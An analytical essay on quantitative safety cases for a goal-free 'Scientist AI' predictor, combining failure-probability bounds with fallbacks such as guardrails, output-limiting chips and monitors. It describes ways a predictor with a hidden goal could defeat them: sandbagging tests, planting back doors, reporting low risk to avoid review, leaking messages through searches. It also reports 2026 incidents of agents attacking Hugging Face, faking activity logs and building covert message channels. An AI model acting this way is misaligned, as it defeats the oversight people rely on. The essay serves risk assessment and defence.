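Few assessors could say exactly how their beliefs about two legs are related, so Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, derive limits from the separate beliefs alone. In one example, an assessor is 95% confident that channel A fails on fewer than one in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that the chance of channel B being imperfect is below 1%. Multiplying these limits gives one in ten million, but the worst case that fits the assessor's beliefs is about one in 20. Both 5% doubts might apply in the same circumstances, and the stated beliefs allow for A always failing and B certainly being imperfect in those circumstances. They find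 that the worst case is usually about as large as the smaller of the two doubts.

Zhao and colleagues get the same one in 20 when channel B only needs to be nearly perfect. They then assume it is certain that A never fails on more than one in 1,000 demands and that the chance of B falling short is never above 10%. These assumptions reduce the worst case to about five in a million. Engineers might be able to justify treating such a limit as certain for a simple chip, but it is hard to see what could justify certainty that the chance of a harmful goal in a large neural network is below 10%.

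Zhao and colleagues also calculate how confident the assessor can be that the failure probability is small. Without the two certainties, the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system fails on fewer than two in ten million demands, because the two 5% doubts add up to at most 10%. This result describes the same beliefs as the one in 20 figure, although it sounds much better. Nothing limits how bad the system could be in the remaining 10%, and for a catastrophic harm that 10% accounts for most of the risk.

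An assessor who can say how uncertain each estimate is can use a less drastic method. Littlewood and Povyakalo prove that multiplying is safe after raising each average by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the possible values spread. In the example of the careful and careless developers, the standard deviation is 0.9 percentage points, so the limit is 0.019², or about one in 2,800. That is twice the correct figure, but it holds however the two beliefs are related.

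People also disagree about independence itself. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (pfd stands for probability of failure on demand), describe engineers who needed to show that a two-channel protection system would fail at most once in a million demands. The engineers claimed failure rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100 for the channels and multiplied them. They believed that these rates were pessimistic enough to make up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo ask instead how much doubt, w, the assessor has that the channels fail together no more often than independent ones would. Then

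P(both fail) ≤ (1 − w) × product of the two rates + w × the smaller rate

With w = 0.1, the engineers' system could fail about 11 times in a million demands, 11 times the limit. For two legs with 1% doubt each, the same w gives about one in 900. This is close to the common-cause figure, although the 10% there was a share of the failures and here it is doubt about independence.

Tests of the whole system can reduce w. In another of their examples, each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and w starts at 0.1. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, w falls below 0.04, and the limit on the probability of joint failure drops from about one in 10,000 to one in 48,000. Like the earlier calculations from test results, this one doesn't apply to a predictor that waits for a particular opportunity.

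### Testing for independence

An assessor can start by writing down everything that must be true for each leg to hold, and marking whatever appears more than once. Take the chemists who test each recommended compound on animals before any patient receives it. If they choose the doses after reading the predictor's explanation, the tests and the case for goal-freeness both depend on the predictor's honesty. The doubts about such shared premises add directly to the risk:

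P(both fail) ≤ doubt about shared premises + product of the remaining doubts

This holds if the remaining doubts are independent. With 0.2% doubt about the shared premises and 0.8% remaining in each leg, the limit on the combined doubt is about one in 485. If the institute could remove the shared premises, the limit would fall to about one in 15,600. Removing them may take less work than collecting more evidence. In this case, someone who hasn't seen the explanation could choose the doses.

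Next, the assessor should assume that the predictor has a harmful goal and argue for each fallback again from the beginning, without using any evidence that depends on the predictor's cooperation:

| Fallback | What it may share with the case for goal-freeness | Value of f to use |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail based on the predictor's own harm estimates | The predictor's honesty | 1 |
| Guardrail based on a second predictor with the same training | The dataset and training method | 1, unless there is evidence that the second predictor would not help the first |
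| Low score on a test of dangerous skills | The predictor's effort in the test | 1, unless fine-tuning makes deliberate underperformance unlikely |
| Chip that limits the output | Nothing, if engineers built and checked it without the predictor | An estimate from inspecting the chip and from studying what harm its limits still allow |
| Animal tests of each compound | Nothing, if the chemists design the tests without the predictor | An estimate of how often the tests miss compounds selected to pass them |

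A deployment with several fallbacks needs a further step, because a goal that defeats one of them may help to defeat another. For the chip and the animal tests,

f = P(chip fails | harmful goal) × P(animal tests fail | harmful goal and chip fails)

The last factor may be much larger than the failure rate of the animal tests alone. If the predictor can send the chemists long messages past the chip, it may also be able to persuade them to skip a test.

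If nobody can show that two protections fail independently, the assessor should assume the worst case, which is that they fail together. Suppose the institute has 1% doubt about goal-freeness, and the chip and the animal tests would each fail 1% of the time against a predictor with a harmful goal. If those failures were independent, the risk would be one in a million, well within a budget of one in 100,000. In the worst case, the risk is one in 10,000, ten times the budget. The institute would then need a fallback that fails in at most one in 1,000 deployments of a predictor with a harmful goal, or evidence that whatever defeats the chip would rarely also defeat the animal tests.

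## How does the answer change with the use of the AI and its capability?

How confident we need to be that the predictor is goal-free depends on f, the chance that the fallbacks fail if it has a harmful goal, and f depends on what people use the predictor for. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues foresee three uses for the Scientist AI: answering scientific questions, checking the actions of other AI agents, and helping to build stronger AI. The comparison below applies the same risk budget of one in 100,000 to each use.

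### Three uses compared

Nobody can measure f for a system that LawZero is still building, so the values in this table are guesses that only illustrate the calculation.

| | Scientific questions | Checking agents | Building stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of the outputs | Small for a rounded probability, large for a proposed experiment | One bit per action ("allow" or "block") | Very large: designs, code and explanations |
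| Exposure | Perhaps hundreds of answers that people act on | Thousands or millions of actions | One flawed design may be enough |
| Fallbacks that could survive a harmful goal | Laboratory tests, output limits, excluded subjects | Permissions and other controls outside the predictor | Proof checks of a few narrow claims |
| Illustrative f | 0.01 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Confidence needed in goal-freeness | 99.9% | about 99.998% | 99.999% |

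Scientific work has the most fallbacks because people usually test an answer before relying on it. A check that misses one in 10,000 harmful answers would give f = 0.01 after 100 attempts. Real laboratory tests may be much less reliable.

The guess of 0.01 also assumes that people write the questions and the predictor returns only numbers. In the 2025 design, the Scientist AI would also propose competing theories, and another trained network would suggest experiments to decide between them, favouring those likely to yield the most information. People would run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data. A written experiment can hide much more than a rounded probability can, such as a step that produces a dangerous by-product. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues would have the Scientist AI screen the experiments, but this check depends on the predictor's honesty. A chemist who reviews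 each experiment without the predictor's help would be a real fallback.

The choice of experiments also affects what data the next predictor learns from. Bengio and colleagues reply that training doesn't reward a predictor for manipulating future data. This is a reason to expect that a predictor won't develop that goal, but it offers no protection if one does.

A predictor that checks agents has fewer fallbacks. Developers can't argue that it is too weak to cause harm, because the 2025 design requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so that the agent can't easily get around it. People can't review every action as fast as agents act, and limiting the predictor's output doesn't stop it from wrongly answering "allow". The remaining fallbacks are controls outside the predictor, such as permissions that stop an agent from deleting files even if the guardrail approves.

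These controls may face a great many attempts. Lu and Bengio report that in a 2026 incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of the agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. If a control misses one harmful item in 10,000, f reaches 0.6 after about 9,000 attempts and 0.999 after 70,000. The guess of 0.6 may therefore be optimistic for a large deployment.

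An honest guardrail can also fail if an agent deceives it. Some of the OpenAI agents developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents investigators examined had tested this on a small scale. A goal-free predictor that relied on such a record could approve a harmful action. This risk is part of m, the risk from misuse and honest mistakes.

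The case for goal-freeness may be weakest for LawZero's first guardrails. Under the 2025 plan, the short-term version would be an existing language model with further training, and only the long-term version would be a predictor trained from scratch. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that a model trained to imitate people could pick up human-like agency. The early guardrail would therefore lack the training method that is supposed to justify confidence in its goal-freeness, even though it would need almost the highest confidence in the table.

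Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI to help work out whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, and if so, how. They would not ask an untrusted agent, because it might propose code with a back door, a hidden weakness that its builders can't detect. They say people could trust the Scientist AI with this work, but that assumes it has no goals. A predictor with a hidden goal could propose the same back door, and switching the predictor off later wouldn't help because the flaw would already be in the new system. The 2026 theorem also gives less support here, since it covers harms that require many errors or very large ones, and a back door might need only a few wrong answers.

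Proof checking could reduce f for parts of this work, such as showing that a design meets a formal specification. But the specification has to rule out the harm, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can write down everything an AI must not do.

If one predictor serves all three uses, it has a harmful goal in all of them or in none, so the strictest use determines how much confidence is needed. A developer who accepts 99.9% confidence for answering scientific questions can't let colleagues use the same predictor to design its successor.

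### If the guesses are off by a factor of ten

The next table shows the confidence needed if f is ten times lower or higher than the guess. Since f is a probability, it can't exceed 1.

| Use | f ten times lower | f as guessed | f ten times higher, up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Checking agents | 99.98% | 99.998% | 99.999% |
| Building stronger AI | 99.99% | 99.999% | 99.999% |

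The more a safety argument relies on a fallback, the more dangerous it is to overrate that fallback. Suppose a developer accepts a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful goal for the scientific use because f seems to be 0.01. If f is really 0.1, the risk is one in 10,000, ten times the budget. For the guardrail, where f seems to be 0.6, the developer can accept only a one in 60,000 chance of a harmful goal. Even if the controls turn out to be useless, the risk is one in 60,000, less than twice the budget.

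Checking agents and building stronger AI need more confidence than the scientific use does at f = 0.01, even if the guesses of f for those two uses are ten times too high. With f as guessed, both need more than 99.99% confidence, the most that Littlewood and Rushby considered credible for simple, thoroughly verified software. With f ten times lower, checking agents needs 99.98% and building stronger AI needs 99.99%, which is just within that limit.

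### Do fallbacks wear out as AI improves?

A more capable predictor may also be better at getting past its fallbacks. Suppose the laboratory check in the scientific use misses one harmful answer in 10,000 today, and misses ten times as many with each new generation of predictors. Over 100 attempts, f goes from 0.01 to 0.095, then to 0.63, and by the third new generation it is almost 1. The confidence needed rises from 99.9% to 99.999%, although the use hasn't changed. The tenfold rate is invented, but if the check got worse more slowly, f would still approach 1, only later.

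Many writers on safety cases expect this kind of decline. Clymer and colleagues order their arguments by how powerful the AI is, starting with inability, then control, then trustworthiness. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on inability but doubt that it will remain the main argument in the long run. According to Dassanayake and colleagues, developers will have to argue that an AI is trustworthy once it is too capable for anyone to control reliably.

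Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare training an AI to training a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but an adult grizzly can take the fish. They argue that some safety methods amount to building a cage around the cub without knowing whether it will hold the adult, which nobody has seen. They would rather avoid training an AI with a goal of escaping. They also compare a superintelligent AI to a chess program that people can predict will win even though they can't predict its moves.

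Bengio and colleagues made a similar argument in 2026. They want to train the predictor so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences, and they contrast this with older work on oracles, which tried to contain a finished superintelligence. On this view, the safety argument has to rely mainly on goal-freeness, because goal-freeness doesn't depend on people being able to outsmart the AI.

The 2026 incidents give some support to the worry about containment. The OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately, but they left notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. When heavy use crashed the service, OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes. The agents then started a new message board by writing their messages as folder names.

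But fallbacks don't all weaken at the same rate. An inability argument fails as soon as the AI acquires the missing skill, and human judgement gets less reliable as AI gets more persuasive. A chip that passes on at most 350 bits a day keeps that limit even if the predictor becomes a thousand times more capable, unless the predictor finds a flaw in the chip. The harm that 350 bits can do may change, however. A proof checker without exploitable flaws also works equally well against a stronger AI. The comparison with the bear is convincing for restrictions that depend on outwitting the AI, but less so for limits that engineers can calculate.

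Bengio, Cohen and colleagues add that people have defeated all the conventional safety mechanisms tried on AI so far. The evidence they cite is about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Those failures are at least as worrying for goal-freeness as for physical limits, because the behaviour that failed was supposed to come from training.

A goal-free AI may also not stay goal-free as it becomes more capable. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect more computing power to make the Scientist AI safer, because its answers get closer to the single correct probability. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* objects that agency might emerge almost inevitably in a sufficiently capable system. If training without goals also produces less capability for the same computing power, a developer who has to match a rival's agent must train a larger predictor for longer,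 which could give an inner optimizer more opportunity to form. Nobody yet knows whether the extra computing power would do more to increase safety or to reduce it.

### Why not rely on one claim?

If fallbacks weaken, the safety argument depends more on goal-freeness, but the evidence for goal-freeness doesn't get any stronger. Dassanayake and colleagues think current methods for showing that an AI is trustworthy are largely insufficient. Buhl and colleagues note that the alternatives to inability arguments lack established methods, and that developers will need these alternatives when the stakes are higher. If the fallbacks fail and nobody can justify 99.999% confidence in goal-freeness, the budget rules out that use of the predictor.

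*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* recommends defence in depth, which means using several protections that can each prevent harm if the others fail. It argues against looking for one extremely dependable technique because catastrophic risks require more reliability than any single method is likely to provide. Every method also depends on people who write code and on hardware that can break, and even a mathematical guarantee may define safety too narrowly.

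The paper checks seven alignment techniques against seven ways they could fail, and the Scientist AI does comparatively well. It avoids four of the problems, including deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals. It's unclear whether it would fail if AI capabilities became extreme or grew suddenly, or if AIs colluded. It does have the remaining problem, reduced performance. The paper rates it as avoiding deceptive alignment because deception arguably requires agency, but this assumes the Scientist AI already lacks goals. If training produced a hidden goal anyway, the AI could deceive people, so the rating shouldn't count as evidence that it has no goals.

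Bengio has supported both positions. The 2025 proposal calls redundancy essential, and in September 2026, Lu and Bengio combined the Scientist AI with controls on the whole system around an agent, reasoning that incidents often result from failures at several levels. The scaffold proposes an action, and the Scientist AI estimates its consequences. Conventional software and independent verifiers check authorisation and whether the agent has the right target. A "harness", which controls the agent's tools and permissions, can then allow the action, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe alternative. A separate monitor, which the agent can't write to and may not notice, receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel.

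Lu and Bengio call the two parts complementary but the controls only "partially independent". They give no failure rates, so we can't tell from their design how far f would fall. That depends on whether the other controls still work when the predictor's outputs are deceptive. If the harness refers an action to a person only when the predictor reports a high risk, a predictor with a hidden goal can avoid review by reporting a low one. A fixed rule, such as sending every request to delete a backup to a person, would prevent this. Random reviews would also help, but reviewing one action in 100 would miss a single harmful action 99% of the time.

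The disagreement is therefore partly about which AI people have in mind. Layers of safeguards can still provide much of the safety for a predictor that answers chemists' questions. But if an AI designs its own successor, there may be no safeguard that would still work if the AI had a hidden goal, and defence in depth would then add little protection.

### What fallbacks cost

Fallbacks can make a predictor much less useful, but how much less depends heavily on the use. A chip that rounds probabilities to the nearest tenth turns both a 1% risk and a 4% risk into zero, although a doctor would want to know the difference. A guardrail that has to recognise small increases in harm couldn't work with such numbers. Laboratory tests take time, and a patient may die while waiting for a compound that turns out to be safe. Checking a proof takes comparatively little time.

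*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* calls such losses a "safety tax". In its extreme example, AI from 2010 can't cause a catastrophe, but a proposal to build nothing more advanced would fail because too many people would have reasons to ignore it. According to the paper, the Scientist AI is likely to have a high safety tax even without additional fallbacks, since it will probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

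If the tax is too high, fallbacks could increase the total risk. Suppose ten laboratories each use a predictor with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about one in 1,000. Strict fallbacks reduce the risk to one in a million per laboratory, but one laboratory gets impatient with them and switches to an agent with a one in 100 chance. The total risk is now about one in 100, ten times higher than before. The numbers are invented, but they show why a risk budget for a single deployment isn't enough to determine whether its fallbacks reduce the total risk. According to the paper, publicly funded projects might accept the tax more easily than companies that fear falling behind.

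Bengio and colleagues reply to a similar objection, that a competitive AI must run experiments, search for information and adapt to what it finds. They say the code around the predictor can do these things, for example by searching databases or running programs, while the predictor stays non-agentic. A trained component may choose the searches, as long as its training rewards better predictions and not effects on the world.

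This answers the objection that a goal-free predictor must be passive, but it doesn't restore the usefulness lost by adding fallbacks. A system that searches the internet no longer has the protection of being offline. If an earlier answer from the predictor can influence what the code searches for, a predictor with a hidden goal could use the searches to send messages out.

### Can a fallback become an excuse?

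With a fallback at f = 0.01, a developer can accept a hundred times as much doubt about goal-freeness, and may be tempted to stop looking for hidden goals too soon. The estimate of f might be wrong, and is likely to get worse as the predictor improves. By then the developer might have many users but little evidence that the predictor is goal-free.

Some fallbacks could make the remaining goals harder to find. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that detecting deception without removing the agency behind it may select for AIs that hide it better. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 predictors, ten of which have harmful goals, and discards every predictor that a monitor flags. If the monitor catches nine of the ten and raises no false alarms, 991 predictors remain, including one with a harmful goal that the monitor missed. The chance that a randomly chosen predictor has a harmful goal falls from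 1% to about 0.1%.

This is progress, but the developer can't also count the same monitor as a fallback that fails only one time in ten. The one harmful goal left is the one the monitor missed, and the monitor may well miss it again after release. If it does, the risk is about one in 1,000, not one in 10,000. The risk could be even higher if the developer keeps changing the training method until the alarms stop, because the changes might teach predictors to avoid the monitor.

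Dropping the fallbacks wouldn't solve this problem, since developers who are overconfident in goal-freeness can just as easily excuse weak fallbacks. It would be better to set the standard for goal-freeness before anyone estimates f. The developer could require the same evidence for the scientific predictor as for the guardrail, and use the laboratory tests to lower the risk further. With a one in 60,000 chance of a harmful goal and f = 0.01, the risk would be one in six million, which would stay well within the budget even if the developer were wrong about the tests by a factor of ten. However, chemists might have to wait a long time for a useful predictor that already met the budget at 99.9%.
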